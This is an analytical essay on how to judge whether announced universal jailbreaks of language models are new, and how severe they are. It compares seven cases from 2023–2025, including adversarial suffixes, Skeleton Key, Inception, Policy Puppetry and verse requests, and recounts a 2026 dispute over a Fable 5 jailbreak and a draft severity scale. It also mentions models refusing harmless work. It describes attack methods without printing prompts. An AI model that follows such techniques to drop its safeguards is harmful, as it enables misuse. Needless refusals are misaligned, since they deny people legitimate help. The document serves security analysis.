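On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak. There were over 100 million possible combinations, so nearly all of the successful ones had probably never appeared before. Someone who found one could have called it a new universal jailbreak and been right in the sense that the exact combination was new. But finding one on a weakly defended model takes so little effort that it is hardly an achievement. A combination that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be much more interesting, because 1,500 combinations of the same techniques had failed on those models.

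The 385 successes on Grok 4.5 are also not 385 separate discoveries, since many share most of their techniques. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate what an attacker would have to spend. They first remove any technique that every combination contains, then measure how similar two jailbreaks are:

overlap = techniques in both / techniques in either

If one jailbreak uses techniques a, b and c, and another uses a, b and d, they share two of four techniques, so their overlap is 0.5. The researchers then calculate how many independent jailbreaks a set is worth. When all the jailbreaks in a set count equally, the formula reduces to:

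effective number = n² / sum of all overlaps

Here n is the number of jailbreaks, and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each jailbreak paired with itself. Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common have an effective number of 100 / 10 = 10. If each pair of different jailbreaks overlaps by 0.5, the effective number is 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, so someone who announced ten new jailbreaks would have found the equivalent of about two.

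The same measure can help a searcher find the closest earlier jailbreak, but a high overlap isn't enough to tell whether the new one is trivial. The measure counts every technique equally, even if one accounts for most of the jailbreak's success, and it ignores how the techniques are combined.

The expert's combinations seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random combinations nearly always did best on the same subjects as the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and subject). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective but didn't uncover different weaknesses. The correlation supports this only indirectly, since two unrelated weaknesses could both be worst in the same subject. But the expert chose from the same 67 techniques, so only the way they were combined could have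 exposed a new weakness.

The study shows that old techniques are enough to produce universal jailbreaks for two leading models. But because it began with known techniques, it too can't show how many announced jailbreaks are recombinations of them. It also left out methods that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to a model's answers. Some evidence suggests that people also find new ideas. In a user study by Yu and colleagues, participants came up with patterns that were absent from the 448 prompts the researchers had collected, though a larger collection might have contained them.

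### What a search can miss

A public search will find only some of the jailbreaks that people already know about. Members of private chat servers may keep a prompt to themselves for months, and people delete public posts. Bounty programmes also keep jailbreaks hidden. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic forbids participants in its main programme to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after the company has fixed them, and that OpenAI's programme has similar rules. Someone may therefore announce a jailbreak that another person reported to the company a year earlier and cannot mention.

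The collection of privately reported jailbreaks may be better than the published one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty participants and government testers who had attacked real safeguards, and only a minority from academic papers. Before that paper catalogued them, a literature search could have missed most of the set. A confidential report isn't public, so it isn't prior art, and someone who later finds the same jailbreak may still be the first to publish it. But the claim that nobody had found it before would be false, and only the company would know.

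Whether a jailbreak is judged new can depend on how finely the searcher sorts jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted conversations from a jailbreaking contest into seven families. The largest, which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounted for 51% of them. Under that scheme, a new jailbreak has about an even chance of belonging to a family that has been public since 2022, regardless of what else it contains. A more detailed scheme can still have broad categories. Of the 507 types that Iyer and colleagues defined, 60 contain ten or more distinct techniques, and one contains 126.

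Very fine categories cause the opposite mistake. The two collections in *WildTeaming at Scale* contained 2,526 and 3,903 groups of tactics, which merged into 5,688, so only about 740 seem to have occurred in both. Either the users of the two services had very different habits, or the method split up many tactics that a person would call the same. Someone who checked a jailbreak against only one collection could easily call it new when the other contained a close variant. It is safer to use families to find candidates, then read them and compare them with the jailbreak technique by technique.

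Searching for matching text is fast, but it mostly catches copied jailbreaks, and it would miss many of those because people adapt them. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected AI companies to have blocked the exact wording of the best-known prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's summary of the study, says that anyone could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes on a search engine. Searching for the text of the finished jailbreak would probably turn up none of those building blocks.

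Language models can search by meaning, so they catch more rewordings, but they make mistakes. Iyer and colleagues checked 200 of their model's classifications by hand and judged 92% to be correct. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the categories themselves, since two people who classified the same attacks put them in the same broad cell of the researchers' grid only 86% of the time. The searcher should ask the model for several candidates and read them all, because the closest precedent may not be ranked first.

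A match shows that someone published the exploit earlier, not that the finder copied it. People who know the same public techniques and attack the same model may well find the same combination independently, so the comparison record should leave out any guess about where the finder got the idea.

Finding no earlier version of a jailbreak is weaker evidence that it is new when precedents are common. Suppose 90 of every 100 announced jailbreaks have a public precedent, and a good search finds it in 80% of those cases. The search would miss 18 precedents, so 28 jailbreaks would appear new, including the ten that are. Of those 28, 18 (64%) would actually be old. If only half of announced jailbreaks had a precedent, 60 would appear new and ten of them (17%) would be old. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if most newly announced jailbreaks reword or recombine earlier ones, even a thorough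 search leaves considerable doubt. After such a search, Tern could defend "we found no earlier version in these sources up to 6 March", with a list of the sources, much more easily than "we have discovered".

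## Announced universal jailbreaks compared with what was already public

Real announcements rarely leave a record as complete as Tern's, because finders hold back their prompts and the closest earlier version may survive only in an old forum thread. Seven well-known claims, made between April 2023 and November 2025, can still be compared with what was public at the time. The verdicts use the five levels of novelty: same text, rewording, old exploit on a new model, new combination and new weakness.

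### A role play and a search program, 2023

The security company Adversa AI made an early claim of a universal jailbreak on 13 April 2023, according to its newsletter *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* (2023). The full title of its *Universal LLM Jailbreak* names ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Bing and Anthropic, followed by "and Beyond". The exploit is a form of role play in which the chatbot narrates a game between invented characters. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a WIRED article, reports that the exploit worked on GPT-4, Bing, Bard and Claude.

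Role play was already the most common idea on the forums, where "Do Anything Now" had been public since at least 8 January. Anyone looking for earlier versions could have started with Jailbreak Chat, a website that Fortune (2023) described on 8 April, five days before Adversa's announcement. Its founder had been collecting prompts from forums since early that year and letting visitors vote on them. Adversa's particular game may not have been among those prompts, but it also relied on role play.

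The prompt's claimed ability to work across chatbots is more interesting. Most prompts written for ChatGPT in 2023 failed on Bing Chat and Bard, so a single prompt that reliably worked on both would have been a real advance in transfer. The published example was weak evidence of this. According to PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*, the prompt got GPT-4 to explain how to start a car without the key, which is a single, fairly mild request on one model. The exploit was therefore a rewording of a known idea. Its transfer between chatbots might have been new, but nobody measured it. The clearest response to prompts of this kind was OpenAI's update of GPT-3.5 seven months later.

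In July 2023 academics published a jailbreak that the forums did not have. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for a suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes a model likely to comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. The program needs access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open models and then tried the suffixes on commercial ones. They believed they were the first to show that automatically generated universal jailbreaks transferred reliably to a wide range of models. People had been writing universal jailbreaks by hand for months, so the claim covers only automatically generated ones.

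"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" openly acknowledges that the three elements of its method "indeed existed in very similar forms in the literature". The aim of the search came partly from handmade jailbreaks, and the search itself was a modified version of AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. The third element was searching across many requests and several models at once. Zou and colleagues claimed credit for the combination. To compare it with AutoPrompt, they used each method to produce one suffix from 25 requests, then tried that suffix on 100 others. On Vicuna, a weakly defended open model, both suffixes worked on 98 of the 100. On Meta's Llama 2, the new method's suffix worked on 84 and AutoPrompt's on 35, so the improvement appeared only on the more resistant model.

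The results on commercial models cover 388 requests.

| Model | Plain request | One suffix, the same for every model | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The middle column is a better test of a universal method than the last column, which people tend to quote, because the middle column shows how a single suffix performed on all five models. On each model, that suffix failed more often than it succeeded. A longer suffix made by joining three others reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5, the only result for a single suffix that comes near the "vast majority" of requests in Anthropic's 2025 definition. The figures for PaLM 2 are generous, since the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success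 if any of them complied. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, but the table does not support that figure for GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suggest that suffixes made for Vicuna worked better on OpenAI's models than on others because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Claude's public website also appeared to have a filter that the version for developers lacked. Some of the researchers' successes came from rewording requests by hand, which is a different and much older method. Where the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them answered.

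The headlines left out this detail. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that anyone could now get harmful information from "any of the leading chatbots", although the attack had failed against Claude 2 about 98% of the time. The researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the method earlier that week. OpenAI thanked them, Google said it would keep improving Bard's safeguards, and Anthropic conceded that there was more work to do. The companies could easily block the published suffixes, but the program could produce as many new ones as anyone wanted. In June 2026 Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and thought its Constitutional Classifiers might be relevant.

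The program was a new combination of techniques, as Zou and colleagues say. The exploit it produced was text that no forum user would have thought of writing, and it made a commercial chatbot drop its refusals. Earlier researchers had searched for such text with automatic methods and reported that they could not find any that worked reliably. Zou and colleagues asked why a "fairly straightforward" method had not appeared before. They guessed that earlier work had concentrated on fooling programs that classify text, where inserting gibberish would have proved nothing. The exploit revealed a new weakness in chatbots, and it has the best claim of the seven to be a discovery in the full sense.

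### Skeleton Key, June 2024

A year later, Microsoft announced what it called a new type of jailbreak. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) described an exploit that persuades a model to give harmful answers with a warning attached instead of refusing. Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had already spoken about the exploit at the company's Build conference, under the name "Master Key". Someone who searched only for "Skeleton Key" would miss this first public appearance and date the exploit too late.

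Microsoft tested the exploit in April and May 2024 and found that it worked on seven models from six companies: Llama 3, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The requests covered eight subjects, including explosives, biological weapons, self-harm and drugs. Microsoft says that all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", but a model that refused would not have counted as affected. It does not say how many requests it made or how often it repeated them. GPT-4 mostly refused, and complied only when the tester put the exploit into the system prompt, which ordinary users of most products cannot edit.

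Prompts very similar to Skeleton Key had been on the forums for a year and a half. They asked ChatGPT to imitate an AI system without ChatGPT's rules. Microsoft argued that Skeleton Key was different because it adds to a model's rules and leaves the originals in place. It also argued that Skeleton Key lets users make forbidden requests openly, whereas an earlier jailbreak called Crescendo required them to approach the subject indirectly.

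The second argument distinguishes Skeleton Key from Crescendo but not from "Do Anything Now", which also let users ask directly. The first describes a real difference in how the prompt works. Whether that difference matters depends on whether Skeleton Key succeeded on models that already resisted the older prompts, and Microsoft reports no such comparison. Microsoft also classifies the exploit as an existing attack type, "forced instruction-following", which is hard to reconcile with its article's title announcing a new one. Skeleton Key is best described as a rewording of a known idea that worked on many of the leading models of the time. That was worth knowing because developers had already had more than a year to train against such prompts.

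Microsoft handled the exploit well. It told the other companies before publishing, changed its own Copilot assistants, and added the exploit to PyRIT, its tool for testing models. It also set up a filter to detect such attempts for customers of its cloud service.

### Inception and Policy Puppetry, April 2025

HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI systems, published its jailbreak on 24 April 2025. The next day, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that warns the public about software flaws, published a notice about two others. CERT's jailbreaks have the earlier provable date, because it had begun notifying the affected companies on 6 March.

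CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak, called "Inception", that asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the safeguards no longer seem to apply. The notice lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral as affected. The other jailbreak alternates between ordinary questions and forbidden ones, and affects all of these except Meta AI. Nearly the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT took as a sign of a shared weakness. CERT gave no success rates and rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

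Researchers may have recognized the name from *DeepInception*, an academic paper from November 2023 that described a jailbreak built from nested fictional scenes and tested it on several models, including GPT-4. The notice does not mention that paper. Its description of the jailbreak closely matches the paper's main idea, but outsiders cannot compare the wording because the notice does not include the prompt. The match doesn't show that the finder knew of the paper. The new finding in 2025 was that eight services were vulnerable, including some that had not existed in 2023. Inception therefore belongs at the third level, an old exploit on new models. The notice claims little more than that. It says that someone "discovered" the jailbreaks, but its argument is about how many products shared the flaw.

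DeepSeek disputed the report's importance, telling CERT that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and that the model had made up the confidential settings it seemed to reveal. The notice marks DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, although its main text lists the service among those affected. It also says that various companies provided statements and changed their services, but it records no statement from any of the other companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X). A reader can't tell from the notice which services were still vulnerable when it came out.

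HiddenLayer's claim was much bolder. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) announced an exploit, later known as Policy Puppetry, that combines role play with a prompt formatted like a policy settings file. They called it a "novel combination" of role play and a technique developed inside the company. Elsewhere HiddenLayer described it as the first single universal technique since the "instruction hierarchy" was introduced, which trains models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. HiddenLayer reported that the exploit worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

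HiddenLayer's claim to be first is open to question. Its own standard was a single technique that worked on nearly all the major models. By that standard, Inception also had a good claim to be first, and CERT was already telling companies about it in early March. HiddenLayer published one day before Inception was made public. It may have had its exploit for months by then, but a date known only to the finder can't establish who was first.

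The word "single" also needs some qualification. According to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, HiddenLayer had to make minor adjustments for some models, which affects whether the claim is about one prompt or a family of closely related prompts. HiddenLayer's pages also differ on whether the claim covers "all" or "nearly all" major models.

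Sceptics answered within hours in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. One called the exploit a variant of telling a chatbot to pretend to be someone else, a trick that had "been around for 4+ years". ChatGPT was not yet two and a half years old at the time, so the figure must include earlier systems or be a guess. Another dismissed the announcement as an advertisement, with reason, since HiddenLayer argued that developers would find the flaw extremely hard to fix and concluded that customers needed external monitoring of the kind it sells. HiddenLayer's commercial interest does not make that conclusion wrong, and Anthropic had reached a similar view about filters outside the model a few months earlier.

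Several people in the discussion tried the exploit for themselves, with mixed results:

- One got nothing from DeepSeek's hosted models or from several models on their own computer.
- Another said that it worked on DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a service that resells access to models.
- Two others reported that Claude and Copilot refused.
- Someone else found that the search service Perplexity answered the question without any jailbreak.

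These attempts are only anecdotes, and they don't establish whether HiddenLayer's original tests were sound. The successful ones went through a reseller, which may not have had the same filters as the companies' own chatbots. They produced only the models' supposed system prompts, and Claude's changed a little on every attempt, which suggests the model was making up at least part of the text, as DeepSeek had said about Inception. The result from Perplexity has no bearing on the exploit.

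The critics were right that half of HiddenLayer's exploit was not new, since requests in odd formats had been a known family since 2023. But the company claimed only the policy technique as its own, and nobody in the discussion pointed to an earlier prompt that used a policy file in this way. It is therefore reasonable to call the exploit a "new combination", as the company did in its more careful sentence. The headline's phrase "novel universal bypass" could lead readers to expect more.

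SecurityWeek quoted HiddenLayer at length but did not quote any of the companies whose models HiddenLayer had tested. Readers could not tell from the article whether any of those companies had confirmed the result or changed anything.

### A forum exploit seven months later, May 2025

Some researchers acknowledge that their jailbreak is not new. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, began with a method that a forum user had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. The team, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, expected companies to have blocked it, but many of the leading models were still vulnerable. The researchers then developed it into what they called a more comprehensive universal jailbreak, which got past the safeguards of nearly all the models they tried.

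The paper states in its abstract that the main idea was already public, but it leaves out almost everything else a checker would need. It does not name the models, give a success rate or explain even in general terms how the exploit works. Ben-Gurion University's publicity made a stronger claim than the paper, quoting Fire as saying that "every model we tested" produced illicit answers, where the paper says "nearly all".

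The secrecy makes the second half of the claim impossible to classify. The researchers' version was a rewording if they only adjusted the forum prompt, but may have been a new combination if they added other techniques. The first half is easier to classify, because a known exploit that still works on current models belongs at the third level by definition. It is also the more important finding, because a determined teenager could have found the same post, and the forum where users swapped such prompts had about 141,000 members.

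The seven months show that the companies had not blocked the exploit, but not that they knew about it. When Fire and colleagues reported it, several companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. By the researchers' account, a direct report achieved little more than the forum post had. The paper gives only their account and does not name the companies, so readers cannot ask the companies for theirs.

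### Requests in verse, November 2025

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) made the best-documented of the 2025 claims in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems by hand, each making a forbidden request, in English and Italian, on subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano gave none.

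With only 20 poems, a single answer changes a model's score by five percentage points. The paper also gives no result for the same 20 requests in plain prose, so the 62% figure doesn't establish how much the verse contributed. The researchers addressed both problems in a second experiment. They used one standard instruction to have a language model turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, then sent the original and verse versions to all the models.

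| Company | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to the same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| Average of all models | 8% | 43% |

The effect is too large and too widespread to be an accident, but "universal" overstates it. Writing requests as poems barely helped against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers less often to poems (0.6%) than to plain requests (2.3%). Smaller models often refused more poems than larger ones from the same company. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have failed to understand the metaphors, much as GPT-3.5 had failed to decode the encoded requests in 2023. Unlike "Do Anything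 Now", the method has no fixed prompt that people can share. Every request needs a new poem, although a language model can write it.

The paper's summary figures need checking against its tables. The abstract says that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, while the introduction says up to three times. The tables show an average increase of about five times, and 19 times for one Qwen model. The text puts the Claude models at 45% to 55% on the handwritten poems, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%.

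The scoring is a more serious problem. Three language models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and their instructions let them count a willing reply to a harmful request as harmful even if it contained nothing useful. All three were also among the 25 models being tested, and one, DeepSeek R1, had written the poems. People checked 600 of the answers and agreed strongly with the three models, which suggests the models applied the rule properly but doesn't show that the rule was sound. Bisconti and colleagues mention evidence that such scorers exaggerate the number of harmful answers, but conclude that their own rates are probably too low. They tested the models with the companies' default settings, without the extra filters that a finished product might have.

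The poetry paper calls poetry a "relatively unexplored domain" and presents its work as the next step in research on changes of style, which others had already shown could get past a model's refusals. DW reports that the idea grew out of the adversarial suffixes of 2023. If a meaningless string could confuse a model, the researchers wondered what a deliberate change of style would do. *Fooling AI with poetry* (The Irish Times, May 2026) quotes Bisconti as saying that poetry was "just one example" of rewriting a prompt in nearly any style. A follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), traces the result to the gaps in safety training that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

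In the comments on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a reader quoted the writer David Gerard's description of the paper as an advertisement "shaped a bit like a paper", because most of its authors worked for DexAI, a company in the AI ethics business. The reader thought the accusation of bad faith might be too harsh, but agreed that verse was "in effect, nothing new", since every language model so far had been open to jailbreaks. By that reasoning, no jailbreak since 2022 could be new, including the suffixes. A dated example of someone using verse to jailbreak a model before November 2025 would be a much better objection, but the comment offers none.

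Early users of ChatGPT asked it for poems about all sorts of things, so such an example may well exist in a screenshot. Even without one, by the paper's own account, the exploit is close to the second level. The idea of moving a request into a style that safety training had neglected was already public, and verse was a new way of carrying it out. The idea would count as new if it were described more narrowly, as "writing the request in verse". The measurement is original either way, because nobody had shown the size of the effect on so many models.

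The researchers contacted all the companies before publication, but eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment. Schneier complained that the researchers should have released the poems, which they withheld for safety, printing a harmless imitation about baking a cake instead. An outsider could approximately repeat the larger experiment by writing a new instruction for the conversion, but could not check the 62%.

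### The verdicts

| Announcement | Closest earlier public example | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI, April 2023 | Role-play prompts on forums | Rewording | Records showing that it worked reliably on Bing and Bard |
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Automatic searches that had not reliably beaten chatbots | New weakness, found by a new combination of methods | An earlier suffix that worked on a commercial chatbot |
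| Skeleton Key (Microsoft), June 2024 | Prompts asking ChatGPT to imitate an AI without rules | Rewording | Proof that it worked where those prompts failed |
| Inception (CERT), April 2025 | *DeepInception*, November 2023 | Old exploit, new models | A prompt that works differently from the paper's |
| Policy Puppetry (HiddenLayer), April 2025 | Role play, and requests in unusual formats | New combination | An earlier prompt that used both in the same way |
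| Fire and colleagues, May 2025 | Reddit post more than seven months earlier | Old exploit, new models; the extended version is unclassifiable | Publication of how the extended version works |
| Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025 | Other changes of style | Rewording, on a broad description of the idea | A narrower description, or an earlier jailbreak in verse |

One of these seven announced jailbreaks was a real discovery, but the seven are not a random sample, so they can't show how common real discoveries are among announced jailbreaks. They became well known because journalists, companies or other researchers took them up, and a claim to have beaten every leading chatbot attracts more attention than a careful report about one. The suffixes are on the list partly because they make a good contrast. Jailbreaks that finders reported privately are missing, and so are the many forum prompts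 that nobody announced. Even if the seven had been drawn at random, one discovery among them would be compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 58%.

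## Measuring what a jailbreak adds to existing tools

How dangerous a jailbreak is depends largely on capability gain, meaning what it lets someone do that they could not do with the tools they already had. Whether the jailbreak is new has little bearing on the danger. The adversarial suffixes of 2023 exposed a new weakness, but in models that could do far less than those of 2026. If a forum prompt from 2023 had removed every safeguard from Claude Fable 5, it would have been an emergency even though the exploit was old.

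Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale, on tests of skills such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give attackers that extra ability, but one that only got Fable 5 to do what Opus 4.8 would do for anyone who asked would add nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much extra ability one jailbreak had made available.

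### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

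Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but did similar work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. By her account, they then needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which the model itself in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that this ability was the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic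 crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026), though security teams often use such code to understand and repair flaws.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. On 12 June it described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor, simple and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By 30 June it had tested this more widely and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. It also listed eight models that could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic objected to withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that if regulators applied that standard to everyone, developers could hardly release new models.

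Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a 13 June post giving the administration's side by David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He also thought Anthropic was inconsistent, because it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and in his view a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious.

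Anthropic could hardly have trained a new classifier in 90 minutes, so it could only withdraw the model or argue its case. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported on 14 June that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Sacks may have been referring to these calls when he described a refusal.

The administration may have had other reasons too. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner questioning whether national security was the real motive, while Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. Such motives might explain why the government acted so quickly, but they are not evidence of how severe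 the jailbreak was.

Anthropic published the better evidence on severity, but it is incomplete. Amazon's test code contained only known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find, so the jailbreak added little or nothing in that test. The test can't show whether the technique would also get Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that weaker models miss, and Anthropic does not report trying this. It also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed, and a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is a much worse tool than one that finds it immediately. Sacks's argument holds only if the technique gave access to abilities that only Mythos had. He asserted that it did, but the government's letter to Anthropic gave no specifics.

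Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day. That is hard to accept, since Fable 5 had refused much the same work a moment earlier. Kahn (2026) also points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the technique to look for weaknesses. In its July description of the classifiers, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that it means to block. The technique therefore seems to have produced some forbidden output. If Anthropic's comparison is right, that output still added nothing for an attacker who had access to any of the other models.

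### The demand for unbreakable safeguards

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. Kahn quotes its argument that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, made a similar point in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. He thought that smaller, cheaper models could already match Fable 5 if given more sophisticated prompts, and that other models would match its creativity and persistence within months.

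Other experts replied that no developer could meet a demand for perfect safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof published the same month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Intuitively, people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, so a finite set of rules will miss some.

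The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long someone would take to find it or how much harm they could do with it, which are the things a company can influence. CNAS accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle but argues that good defences can make exploits as difficult as possible. Sacks had also asked for less than perfection, namely a fix for one jailbreak that the government already knew about. The strongest reply came from Moussouris, who wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

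She was half right. Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the technique, but the company acknowledged, without giving a figure, that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day, and that most of the organisations in greatest need of help would never qualify for access to Mythos.

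Fable 5 was already refusing many harmless requests before this change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which the model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result of any model. When refusals counted as wrong answers, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The drop shows how much broad safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness, but it doesn't measure the effect of the new cyber classifier, because the questions were about science. Some extra false alarms were justified if the technique could have found harder flaws that weaker models missed, but Anthropic's evidence leaves that open. If it couldn't have, blocking it made defenders' work harder without improving security.

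### The four criteria of the draft scale

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what it gives an attacker and two about how soon it could cause harm.

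**Capability gain** is how far a single successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, including public hacking software and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up real experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. For example, if a model reports a hundred flaws and only five are real, the attacker must be able to tell which five.

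**Breadth of capability gain**, which Anthropic also calls universality, is how many targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. It matters most when an attack has several stages, because a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to carry out an attack once you know the jailbreak. A method scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. This score depends on the attacker's skill with language models, while capability gain depends on their skill at hacking. A jailbreak could therefore be easy to use but useful only to expert hackers.

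**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Under that wording, a simple trick reported confidentially could get either score. According to Moussouris, Amazon's technique was such a trick. The full score seems more sensible in these cases, because secrecy offers little protection when other users are likely to find the same trick. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues reinvented known strategies on their own.

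### From scores to a level

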